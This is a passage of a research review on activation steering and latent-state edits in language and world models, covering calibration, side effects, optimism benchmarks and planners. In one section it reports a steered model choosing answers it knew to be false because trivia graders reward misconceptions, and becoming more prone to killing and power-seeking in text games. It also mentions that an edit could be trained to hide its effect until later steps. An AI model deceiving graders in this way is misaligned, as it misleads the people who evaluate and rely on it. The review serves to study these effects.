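The researchers corrected the models' stated confidence by choosing the steering strength separately for each question. The accuracy probe supplied a target, such as 40%. They used practice questions to find the strength that produced an average stated confidence of 40%, then applied it. On the mathematics problems, this reduced calibration error from 15 points to 4 in Llama, from 35 to 3 in Mistral and from 36 to 11 in Qwen. The method takes a lot of computation because each confidence figure is the average of 50 steered answers.

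This method comes closer to repairing honesty than CORAL does, because it aims to match the model's report to an internal estimate. But whether it succeeds depends on what the probe found. A probe trained on known results might combine signs that a problem is hard, such as its topic, into an estimate that the model never forms. The repaired figure would then be better calibrated without being the model's own belief.

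Steering a model's confidence also reduced its accuracy when it had to state its confidence and solve the problem in the same answer. In that setting, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.63 at one layer. The more the edit changed the stated confidence, the more accuracy fell. Miao and Ungar avoided this loss of accuracy by steering only a separate run in which the model just rated its confidence. A forecasting model that analyses a question and gives a probability in one answer may have the same problem.

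### Side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering toward one behaviour changes others. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B toward about 50 behaviours each, such as taking the initiative or being concise. Another language model then scored the outputs from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for vectors in random directions.

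About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse. Length alone explained at most 19% of the effects.

Many of the side effects were asymmetric. Steering toward one behaviour changed a second, but steering toward the second either did not affect the first or changed it in the opposite direction. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. An engineer who steers a forecaster to disclose more uncertainty could also get a shallower analysis.

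This asymmetry makes a common safety check unreliable. The check measures the angle between two steering vectors and assumes that they will not interfere if the angle is large. The angle is the same whichever vector comes first, so it cannot predict effects with opposite signs. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained 23% of the variation in side effects.

They did better by estimating how a vector changes on its way through the network. From fewer than 2,100 ordinary outputs per model, they learned how activations at the steered layer relate to activations four to five layers later. They used this to estimate where a steering vector would end up, and compared the result with a probe for each behaviour. Among the 10% of side effects they expected to be largest, they correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time. Always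 guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The method was less good at predicting the size of side effects, and knowing which behaviours are easy to disturb in general worked better for that.

These results depend heavily on the model that did the scoring. A second model agreed with it closely, but blind human ratings matched its ordering on only 4 of 15 headline behaviours. Ong and colleagues measured behaviour rather than probabilities, so their work shows that steering often has unintended effects, but not how much error it adds to a forecast.

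A smaller experiment shows how a side effect of steering can make a model assert falsehoods. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), researchers built a vector from answers in which a model claims to be conscious and answers in which it denies this. They added the vector to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B and asked the models to rate statements about themselves. Steering raised or lowered ratings for mental attributes, such as having feelings, but it moved ratings for plainly false claims, such as holding a passport, by almost the same amount. The vector seems to have captured a general tendency to affirm things, and the researchers did not treat the results as evidence about consciousness. A vector for "the bridge opens on time" could have the same defect, and asking the steered model to rate unrelated false claims would be an easy way to check.

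### Expecting an automated grader

In September 2026 researchers published early results from steering Qwen3.6-27B toward expecting a particular kind of grader. They built the steering vector from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that a script would check its answer, and in the other that a person would read and rate it. They then added or subtracted the average difference in the model's activations at one layer while the model did unrelated tasks.

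Moderate steering toward the human grader raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and steering toward the script lowered it. Steering also changed how often the model gave answers it had identified as false. In some of its written reasoning, the model worked out the right answer, noted that trivia tests often reward popular misconceptions, and chose the misconception. These answers were dishonest because they contradicted what the model had just concluded. The experiment did not collect probabilities, so it provides no evidence about calibration.

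In a smaller follow-up, the model scored 88% on TruthfulQA when steered toward the human and 80% when steered toward the script. With a random vector of the same size, it scored 85% and 86%. The original prompts were flawed because they varied both who graded the answer and what earned a good grade, with the script checking for correctness and the person judging overall quality. The follow-up used a separate vector for each difference, and each produced a smaller gap of about four points.

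Steering toward the script did not make the model more dishonest in every setting. In text-based adventure games, it became less likely to deceive or manipulate other characters, though more likely to kill and to seek power. The researchers think the vector may bring out a different persona, perhaps one that treats every task as a game to win. Nobody would have expected these changes from the vector's description, and they do not match any outcome that a client wanted. They are distortions in the sense used here, but of conduct and honesty rather than of a forecast.

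### What OptimismBench measures

*OptimismBench* looks for a bias toward good outcomes without needing to know what actually happened. It describes 60 situations involving exams, projects, business, health and so on. For each one, it asks a model for the probability of the good outcome and, separately, for the probability of the bad outcome. The two outcomes are complementary, such as passing and not passing an exam, so the answers should add up to 100. If s⁺ is the answer about success and s⁻ the answer about failure, the score is

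Skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻)

In the benchmark, a positive skew counts as optimism and a negative skew as pessimism. By this standard, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with skews from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic. When the description included the true probability, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared.

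These labels do not follow from the formula, which simplifies to s⁺ + s⁻ − 100 and so stays the same if success and failure are swapped. Suppose the bridge has a 70% chance of opening on time. A model that gives 85% for "on time" and 15% for "late" is too optimistic, but its skew is 0. A model that gives 70% for "on time" and 45% for "late" has a skew of +15, though its only error is that its figure for delay is too high. A positive skew means a model tends to give high figures for whichever outcome the question mentions.

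The separate averages confirm this. GPT-5.4-mini, with a skew of +13.1, gave good outcomes an average probability of about 57% and bad outcomes about 56%. *OptimismBench* describes this as inflation of both figures, not optimism. Claude Sonnet gave good outcomes about 43% and bad outcomes about 49%. That looks more like real pessimism, but the situations are invented and have no actual outcomes, so no one can say what the right averages would be.

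The benchmark therefore measures inconsistency, not error. Inconsistency is still a serious defect in a forecaster, because the answer depends on how the question is asked. It was also hard to remove. A warning about optimism bias offset only about a third of GPT-5.4's skew. In a related test, five models received evidence that grew steadily stronger or weaker, and their probabilities moved the wrong way at some point in 27% to 47% of cases.

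*OptimismBench* also compared 11 base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat versions their developers trained from them. The chat version had a lower skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, but a higher skew in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points.

| Model | Skew of base version | Skew of chat version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
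| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |

A change in the same direction could make one model more consistent and another less. Further training made Qwen3-14B almost perfectly consistent but made Qwen3-1.7B less consistent. Among the Llama models, the largest became less consistent and the smallest became more consistent. Some of these comparisons are unreliable because the two largest Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time.

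Further training changes a model's weights, so none of this is evidence about activation edits. It is also not a swap test, because the benchmark does not vary which outcome someone wants. *OptimismBench* comes closest when it changes whether the situation concerns a stranger, a friend or the user. This made a difference of less than two points in the two models tested, which suggests that their inconsistency does not come from flattering the user.

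### Can an edit change a desire but not a probability?

If a planning model represents its goals separately from its probabilities, engineers could in principle change its goals without making its forecasts worse. Several experiments are relevant, but they don't settle whether this is possible.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) paired one of two meaningless "zones" with a pattern of activations associated with good or bad states, then switched the steering off and let the model choose between the zones. In seven open models, the earlier steering affected the choice, and stronger steering had a larger effect. This held even when all the visible text was identical and only the stored activations differed. The effect was almost absent in a base model and appeared during training on human preferences. The experiment did not test forecasts, so it does not show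 how a preference created this way would affect a forecast about the preferred zone.

Choices between gambles are harder to interpret because they involve both values and probabilities. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 such choices. Each time, they kept the gamble it chose and replaced the other, so that the surviving gambles together indicated its preferences. They then looked for a direction in the model's activations that predicted those preferences. Adding that vector made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model choose them less often. A vector made in the usual way, from lists of words for risk and safety, had little effect on choices.

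One test question offered $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. Suppose a model values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less. The certain payment is then worth 54.8 and the gamble 50.6, so the model takes the certain payment. If an edit makes the model value every dollar equally, the gamble becomes worth $3,200 and the model switches. The model would also switch if it still valued money by its square root but the edit made it treat the 80% chance as 90%, because the gamble would then be worth 56.9. We can't tell from the choice alone whether the edit changed how the model values money or how it treats probabilities.

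The same vectors changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 real activities are, from bungee jumping to betting on horses. For the vector built from the 3,000 choices, steering affected the ratings most at layer 8 and the choices most at layer 39, so an edit at the right layer might affect one more than the other. But a risk rating combines how likely a bad outcome is with how bad it would be, so it doesn't measure probability alone either.

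*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models toward fear and fitted separate curves for three influences on their choices: the value they place on money, the extra weight they give losses over gains, and the weight they give a stated probability. The third curve comes closest to measuring a forecast, but it shows how much a known probability affects a decision, not how likely the model judges an event to be. A person can likewise accept that a plane crash is extremely unlikely and still avoid flying for fear of one. In several tasks, steering only the model's written reasoning changed its choices about as much as steering the whole answer, which suggests that fear acts largely through the reasoning.

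Plausibility also has its own direction in a model's activations. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about probable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, with ones about improbable events, such as chilling it with snow. The direction that separated the two groups matched people's ratings of how likely events are, and was much less related to how pleasant or exciting a sentence was. This gives some reason to hope that a model can keep likelihood separate from desirability.

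They also steered two small models with vectors of this kind. After "Someone fed the child with a", the unedited Gemma-2-2B continued with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When steered toward the impossible, it continued with "video game" and "snake". These results are preliminary, and writing about an impossible event, as a novelist might, is different from expecting it.

A more direct test would be to ask the same edited model for both a preference and a forecast. Researchers could attach a good or bad association to one side of a fair coin, as Berg and Kaiser did with their zones, and then ask which side the model prefers and how likely each side is. If the preference changed and the forecast stayed at 50%, the edit would have changed only the preference. But a coin is an easy case, because the model can already give the right answer. Mayraz found that the bias in people was smaller when the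 evidence left less room for doubt, and the same could be true of models.

### The missing experiment

A search of research preprints found no experiment that steers a language model and then scores its forecasts on real-world questions with known outcomes. Researchers do score unsteered models this way. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), for example, the best single language model had a Brier score of 0.095 on 4,974 questions about events, while a calibrated outside forecast scored 0.076. Combining the two kinds of forecast lowered the score to about 0.073. These differences are small, so a test of steering would also need thousands of questions.

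The choice of questions would affect the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Using rare events would also hide most of the damage from an edit, because a shift in log-odds barely changes a forecast near 0.

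The missing experiment would use several thousand questions whose answers became known only after the model's training data ended. Researchers would tell the model which answer a client wants and switch that answer between otherwise identical runs. They would collect forecasts without an edit, with steering vectors for and against the client's preferred outcome, and with random vectors of the same size. They would then compare Brier scores, log scores and calibration separately for wanted and unwanted outcomes, to find out whether each edit made the forecasts more accurate, made them less accurate, or shifted them toward what the client wanted.

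## Do edits to a world model's imagined state last?

Some edits to a world model's imagined state fade within a few steps, while others persist or grow, depending on the model, the task and the part of the state edited. A world model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so one edit can affect a whole imagined future.

### How a world model imagines

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, divide such a model into two parts. An *encoder* turns observations and past actions into a latent state z. A *dynamics model* f then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action a:

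z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)

Applying f repeatedly, without new observations, produces an imagined future called a *rollout*. Other components can decode each latent state into a picture or a forecast, or score it by predicting a reward. In the bridge example, the encoder processes the site reports, and f predicts the project's latent state one week at a time under a given plan. A decoder could then estimate the length of deck built by each week.

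A search planner compares many rollouts that start from the same state. The planner in *JEPA-Anything* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates many sequences of actions, rolls each one forward and estimates its total reward. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the new situation. A learned policy can instead practise inside rollouts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, points out that prediction errors then affect the policy's training and not just one choice of action.

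Models also differ in how they keep track of the past. DreamerV3 is recurrent, so it updates a memory at every step, and it combines this memory with a random sample that represents the current situation. STORM's transformer stores a record of earlier steps and uses it for each new prediction. DIAMOND has no separate memory and generates each video frame from the previous four. An edit can change the encoded starting state, the memory, or the prediction of the next state.

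### Why an edit fades, persists or grows

How long a single edit to the bridge model's latent state lasts depends on what it changes. If the edit changes this week's weather from wet to dry, its effect on the weather soon fades, because the weather in two months hardly depends on the weather now. It may still affect the bridge for longer, because the imagined crews could lay extra deck during the dry week. If the edit adds 20 metres of deck, the imagined bridge stays 20 metres ahead of where it would have been without the edit. If it adds a crew that lays 5 metres a week, the lead reaches 40 metres after eight weeks. Any lead disappears once the bridge would have been complete without the edit.

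In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a general rule for small edits. If δ is the difference between the edited and unedited states, the difference one step later is approximately Jδ, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the next state is to the current one. After eight steps, the edit has been multiplied by eight such matrices. If the state were a single number and J were 0.7 at every step, about 6% of the edit would remain. With J = 1 all of it would remain, and with J = 1.1 it would more than double.

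A real latent state has many dimensions, and the matrices can shrink an edit in some directions while stretching it in others. They can also rotate an edit so that it raises a forecast at first but lowers it later. Because J depends on the actions, an edit may last under one plan and fade under another.

New observations can also remove an edit. *Flying on Imagination* (2026), a study of drone navigation, reports that prediction errors accumulated as rollouts grew longer, and suggests returning periodically to fresh sensor readings. Fresh readings should correct an edited state in the same way, although some of the edit may survive if it changed a memory that the model keeps between observations.

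### One edit in three world models

Yao and colleagues measured how long edits last in DreamerV3, STORM and DIAMOND on three tasks: Crafter, a survival game on a grid; Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart; and CoinRun, a platform game. Each model received some real frames and made four predictions without an edit. The researchers edited the next prediction, then let the model run on its own for eight more steps.

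Their main edit was *activation patching*, which replaces an activation with the one the model computes when given real observations from that moment. This inserts true information, so the edit is an attempt to correct the model's imagined state. They also ran each rollout without the edit, using the same starting point, actions and random numbers, so any difference between the two rollouts must come from the edit.

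In one CoinRun rollout, patching STORM raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later accuracy was down to 70.0%, lower than before the edit, which could suggest that the edit had stopped helping. But accuracy in the unedited rollout had fallen to 61.3%, so the edit was still worth almost nine points. Yao and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and its effects are larger than average. These are the average gains over unedited rollouts, in percentage points:

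| Model | Task | Gain at the edited step | Gain eight steps later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.2 | 8.0 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 6.0 | 12.7 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| STORM | Cartpole | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.2 | 2.7 |

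The tasks measure accuracy differently, so gains can only be compared within a task. The gain shrank in six of the nine combinations and held steady or grew in the other three. DIAMOND's gain doubled on Cartpole but mostly disappeared on CoinRun, where the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero, so how well an edit lasts can depend on the task as well as the model.

Activation patching needs the real observation, which a planner looking into the future does not have. Yao and colleagues so also tested ten methods that learn an edit from past examples, but these were much weaker than patching. A difference of averages, similar to the steering vectors used in language models, changed accuracy by less than half a point at the edited step in every combination. Across all ten methods, 25 of 90 edits helped on the examples used to tune them but did harm on new ones.

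Harm can also grow after the edit. One method made DIAMOND's Cartpole predictions 0.7 points worse at the edited step, which could have been chance, but 3.1 points worse eight steps later. Someone who checked only the edited prediction might have missed the problem.

The researchers also trained an edit to improve the four predictions after the edited one. With DIAMOND on Cartpole, this raised accuracy by only 0.3 points at the edited step but by an average of 3.2 points over the next eight steps. The approach was unreliable, and on CoinRun it made DIAMOND's edited prediction 8.7 points worse. Still, the Cartpole result suggests that someone could train a misleading edit to have most of its effect later.

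### Which part of the state carries the edit?

To find out how an edit persists, Yao and colleagues left it in place for one step and then restored a single part of the state to its value in the unedited rollout. If the later effect disappeared, the edit had persisted through that part. Restoring every part reproduced the unedited future exactly. The next table shows the average gain from activation patching on Cartpole, 9 to 24 steps after the edit. For DIAMOND, "current prediction" means the newest frame and "memory" means the three frames before it.

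| Model | Nothing restored | Current prediction restored | Memory restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIAMOND | 12.9 | −1.2 | 12.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| STORM | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

In DIAMOND, the newest frame carried the edit. In DreamerV3, the memory carried it, even though the researchers had edited only the current prediction. The model had used the edited prediction to update its memory, so correcting the prediction one step later was too late to undo the edit's effect. In STORM, the current prediction and the memory each carried some of the effect.

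Restoring one part creates a mixed state that the model would not normally produce, and this could itself change the forecast. To check, the researchers repeated some of the tests with random edits of the same size. The clearest result was for a learned edit to DreamerV3 on Cartpole, where restoring the memory removed 4.7 points of the edit's gain, compared with about 0.05 points after a random edit. Only 5 of the 12 such comparisons showed a clear difference.

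### Putting a model on a chosen course

An edit can also make a model predict the consequences of something that didn't happen. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, studied a recurrent model of two discs that move around a square arena and can collide. The model's latent state has 192 numbers. They wanted the model to predict what would happen if one disc had a different horizontal or vertical velocity.

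They first gave the model 1,024 pairs of observations that differed only in one such velocity, and recorded the difference between the latent states in each pair. They then extracted the four directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences, and fitted a formula that calculates how much to add in each direction from the discs' current positions and velocities and the desired change. For a new case, they added the resulting vector once and ran the model for 12 steps without further observations or edits.

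A simulator generated the discs' motion, so Liu and Chen could calculate the true course after each change of velocity and compare the model's rollout with it. They repeated this on three newly trained models. Without collisions, the edited rollouts met all the accuracy criteria in 87%, 100% and 71% of cases. Where a collision was due and the edit substantially changed the later course, the figures were 91%, 92% and 97%. Two of the three models passed both tests, which was the standard for success they had set in advance. Random edits of the same size failed, as did edits aimed at the wrong disc or at the wrong time.

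The same four directions worked for changing both of a disc's velocities at once, although Liu and Chen had fitted the formula only to single changes. Edits to position did not pass. Their rollouts looked accurate enough, but so did rollouts with a random edit or no edit, so the accuracy was not evidence that the intended edit had worked.

Liu and Chen estimate that after one step only 2–3% of the edit's strength remains in the four edited directions, while the rest has spread through the other dimensions, and they do not conclude that the model represents the scene in four dimensions. They also make no claim about models that work from video, larger scenes or random environments. Half of this model's training examples included velocity changes like the ones they tested, and a model without such training might respond less well.

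### Imagined and real consequences

Even when an edit puts the intended fact into the latent state, the rollout will be wrong if the model mispredicts that fact's consequences. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested this by comparing the effects of the same actions in a simulated environment and in a model's rollouts. The interventions were ordinary actions, such as pulses to a robot's motors, rather than internal edits.

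Three versions of a model called LeWorldModel represented the current speed of a simulated running robot reasonably well, but their predictions of how an action would change its speed over five steps were worse than predicting no change. The latent state as a whole moved in roughly the right direction, so a general measure of its error would have looked reassuring. But the part that represented speed moved in almost entirely the wrong direction, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too far. Five versions of another model, PreJEPA, underestimated the effects of actions but did not make this severe error.

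A world model's rollouts can also fail to reflect a change in physics. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) altered a physical parameter in a simulation of a walking robot. The robot's actual reward fell from about 650 to 200, but DreamerV3's rollouts did not reflect the change, even though they started from observations made after it.

Even if an edit lasts, the resulting forecast may not match what would happen in the real world. If someone edits a model of a bridge project so that the steel has already arrived, the rollout shows what the model predicts would follow from early steel. That prediction may be wrong even if the steel really does arrive early.

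### What an edit could cost a planner

Cui and colleagues measured how editing a planner's latent state affects the real reward it earns. They divided the state's 32 numbers into four groups and replaced one group at a time with its average value throughout planning. In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running robot, the real reward fell in all five trained models for two of the groups, and in four of the five for the other two. These edits removed information without favouring any outcome. None of the experiments above measured what a planner loses from a single edit that favours one outcome, so the rest of this argument is an inference.

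Suppose a planner uses a contractor's world model to compare two plans. Plan A is worth $2,000 a week less than plan B, but an edit raises A's predicted value by $8,000 in the first week. If the effect halves every week, the edit adds $15,000 to A's predicted value over four weeks. This is more than the true difference of $8,000, so the planner chooses the worse plan. Over twelve weeks, the true difference is $24,000, but the edit's total effect never reaches $16,000, so the planner chooses correctly. If the edit persists and adds $8,000 every week, the planner chooses wrongly over any number of weeks.

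Repeatedly restarting from new observations partly protects a planner from a single edit. But if the edit is reapplied each time the planner runs, even one that fades quickly can affect every decision, because it distorts the first steps of each new rollout.

As with the choice between bets, an edit to the starting state misleads the planner only if it changes how the plans rank. *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a method that chooses a robot's actions by imagining the alternatives, likewise needs correct rankings but not calibrated rewards. A false 20 metres of deck would change the ranking, because it would make hiring crews now look better without improving the plan to wait by as much.

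The damage an edit does also depends on how much the controller relies on rollouts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that some controllers earned high rewards even though their models' rollouts were inaccurate. When they removed the components of TD-MPC2 trained to predict rewards and choose actions, and planned with its latent dynamics alone, rewards dropped sharply on two of the three image-based tasks. An edit that persists in the rollouts might therefore do little damage to a controller that barely uses them, and much more to one that depends on them.

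A persistent edit can also be hard to notice, because the later predictions may all be consistent with it. If an edit adds 20 metres of deck that doesn't exist, the model predicts that the crews will finish early, the road will open early and toll income will start early. The contractor may discover the mistake only by measuring the real deck.

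## Why does a model pushed toward success expect good luck, and when does that help?

A model pushed toward success predicts good luck because past successes usually involved some. If the model treats the actions and the chance events in a successful record alike, it will repeat the actions and also predict that the chance events will go well again. These predictions mislead a planner, who can choose only the actions. But the same optimism can help a system that is still learning, because it leads the system to test options it has wrongly rejected.

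### What success implies about chance

Suppose next spring is equally likely to be dry or wet, and the bridge opens on time after 90% of dry springs and 50% of wet ones, or 70% overall. Dry springs with an on-time opening make up 45% of all cases, and wet ones 25%. If the model is told that the bridge opens on time, it should therefore give a dry spring a probability of 45/70, or 64%. If it is told that the bridge opens late, that probability should be 17%.

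Both answers are correct for bridges whose outcome is already known. But a contractor planning for next spring needs the original 50%, because wanting the bridge to open on time does not change the weather. If the model gives 64% when the city uses it and 17% when the ferry company does, its weather forecast reflects what the user wants to happen.

The general result comes from *control as inference*, in which the planner assumes that a plan succeeded and works out which actions probably led to that. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each step a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(r), where r is the reward for that step. (This is a valid probability only if rewards are zero or negative, which can be ensured by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them.) Assuming "yes" at every step multiplies the probability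 of each possible future by the exponential of its total reward, so it is a tilt whose score is the reward.

The tilt also changes the forecast of what each action leads to. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and then to success is p(s′|s, a) · P(success|s′), provided that s′ includes everything relevant to the future. Dividing by the overall probability of success gives

p(s′|s, a, success) = p(s′|s, a) · P(success|s′) / P(success|s, a)

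The forecast probability of a next state rises if success is more likely from that state than it was before the action's result was known. When an action has only one possible result, these two chances of success are equal, so the forecast is not distorted.

Suppose a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, for an average of −8, while a safe action always returns 5. A model learns from 500 records of each action, including about 50 wins and 450 losses from the gamble. If the model is then asked for a return of 10, only the 50 wins match, so it picks the gamble and forecasts a certain win. More data would not help, because every record with a return of 10 would still be a winning gamble.

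Levine's version is less abrupt, because a payment of 5 also counts as a partial success. If we subtract 10 from every reward, the gamble's chance of "success" is almost exactly 10%, and the safe action's is exp(−5), or about 0.7%. The table shows how the result depends on the strength of the tilt when the two actions start out equally likely.

| | Probability of choosing the gamble | Forecast chance of winning it |
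| --- | --- | --- |
| No tilt | 50% | 10% |
| Weak tilt (rewards divided by 10) | 27% | 45% |
| Full tilt | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Full tilt, true odds kept | Almost 0% | 10% |

With the weak tilt, the model usually makes the right choice, but its predicted chance of winning is more than four times too high. Someone who checked only its choices could miss the error.

In the ordinary calculation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the logarithm of the average of exp(V), where V is the value of the next state. The exponential lets one excellent outcome outweigh many terrible ones. Levine compares this to assuming that the agent has some control over the environment, and warns that the resulting policies can be disastrous. Levine's remedy, shown in the last row, is to require the forecast of the environment to match its true behaviour, so that the assumption of success changes only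 the actions. An action's value then depends on the plain average of V. In the example, this average is −18 for the gamble and −5 for the safe action (after the subtraction), so the model almost never gambles.

### Asking a model for a high return

Some planning systems choose the action that usually came before a return as high as the one requested. *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes one such system. Researchers train it on recorded sequences of states, actions and returns, and at run time the user enters the desired return as part of the input. Conditioning on a desired return distorts forecasts in the same way as an internal edit. In the system's original tests on Atari games and simulated robots, requested and achieved returns were highly correlated.

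Those tests involved little randomness. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) introduces three with more. In the simplest, one action always gives a reward of 1, while the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of these gambles averages −2.5 but sometimes gives 1. If the training data contain equal numbers of each action, a third of the records with a return of 1 come from this gamble. A model that copied those records exactly would therefore choose it a third of the time and average −0.17. The trained Decision Transformer's return was −0.02, whereas the safe action would have given 1.

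Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, the method reliably achieves a goal if and only if telling the model about the goal leaves its forecasts of the environment unchanged. This means the fraction in Levine's formula must always equal 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a related proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, whose conditions for finding the best policy include an almost deterministic environment and data that cover expert behaviour.

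*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compares Decision Transformer with Trajectory Transformer, a related system that predicts states as well as actions. To plan, Trajectory Transformer generates many possible futures and keeps those with the highest predicted returns. This is like simulating a hundred building seasons and discarding those in which the steel comes late. Suppose one action returns 10 or −10 and another returns 6 or 4, with equal probability in each case. The second is better on average, 5 against 0, but the best single future begins with the first, so Trajectory Transformer chooses the first. Decision Transformer does the same if someone asks it for a return of 10.

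Villaflor and colleagues tested both systems in a simple driving simulation. A car follows another vehicle, which brakes hard at the last moment in half of the trials and speeds away in the other half. The car earns reward for distance and loses 100 if it crashes. It gets no advance signal of which kind of trial it is in.

| Controller | Average return | Trials without a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
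| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the average return of the best driver in the data | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, request tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, standard search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
| Villaflor and colleagues' method | 78.5 | 100% |

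When asked for the highest return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the vehicle ahead braked. It drove as if the other vehicle would always speed away, because it had done so in all the best records. Asking for a lower return made the model safe but too cautious when the road was clear. Finding a good compromise required trying different requests in the simulator, which would be risky on a real road.

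### Separating choice from chance

Villaflor and colleagues propose using two models, one for the car's behaviour and one for everything else. Each has a few hidden switches. A switch in the first model might control whether the car follows closely or keeps its distance, while one in the second might control whether an oncoming vehicle turns or goes straight. The planner tries every combination of settings (at most 256), finds the worst return for each driving style, and chooses the style whose worst return is highest. This prevents it from choosing an action on the assumption that the traffic will respond favourably.

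In more realistic driving simulations, the evidence that optimism hurts performance is weaker. On 25 routes through an unfamiliar town, the new method completed 96% of trips. Decision Transformer completed 92% when asked for the highest return, Trajectory Transformer completed 89%, and a model that only imitated the recorded drivers completed 95%. On a harder set of routes, the new method scored 68.5 and the optimistic Decision Transformer scored 63.4, but Decision Transformer's score varied by 13 points between training runs, and the two had similar collision rates. A Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned request scored 70.4, higher than both. Each method was trained only three times. The simple simulation isolates the effect of optimism much better, because only one event in it is random.

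Planning for the worst case errs in the other direction, toward pessimism. Suppose one action gains 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 10 otherwise, while another always gains 5. The first is worth 9.8 on average, but a planner that compares worst cases will choose the second. That choice may be reasonable when the loss is a crash, but the planner can decide how much risk to accept without changing the forecast.

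Paster and colleagues keep a single model but change what the user can ask for. They sort recorded sequences into groups, and train the sorting so that a sequence's group does not help predict how the environment will respond. A group can then reflect what the agent did, but not its luck. They label each sequence with its group's average return, and the user asks for one of these averages. In the earlier example, all the gambles would form one group with an average of −8, and the safe actions another with an average of 5. The user could not ask for 10, and asking for the highest available return would produce the safe action. On the three random tests, this method scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81 out of 1.0, while Decision Transformer scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57.

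### Plans that the environment cannot carry out

Reward can push a forecast beyond good luck, into futures that could not happen at all. This is a known problem in diffusion planners, which generate a whole plan at once, including both the actions and the states that should result. A diffusion planner starts from random numbers and removes a little noise at each step until a plausible sequence remains. At each step, the model proposes an average μ and a variance Σ for the slightly cleaner sequence. *Reward guidance* replaces the average with

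μ + αΣg

where g is the direction in which the plan's score rises fastest, and α is the strength. Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, describe this as the standard way to steer a trained diffusion planner toward a new goal. It is an internal edit, made to the sampling process.

An exact tilt leaves impossible futures at zero probability, but guidance only approximates a tilt. It changes the states and actions together, and nothing in the formula makes the states match what the actions would cause. For example, if a crew lays 5 metres of deck a week, a guided plan might schedule one crew for ten weeks and show 80 metres of finished deck, though the crew would finish only 50.

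*MetaDiffuser* (Ni, Hao and colleagues, 2023) shows a case of this in a simulated hopping robot. The generated plan looked good, but the robot's movements departed from it when the robot carried out the planned actions. The researchers added a second guide alongside reward guidance. It uses a separate world model to predict where each action leads and pushes the plan toward those predictions. With the best weight for this second guide, average reward rose from 293 to 357 for the hopping robot and from 327 to 368 for a walking one. In a simple navigation task, however, too much weight on it made the plans overcautious and the results worse than with reward guidance alone.

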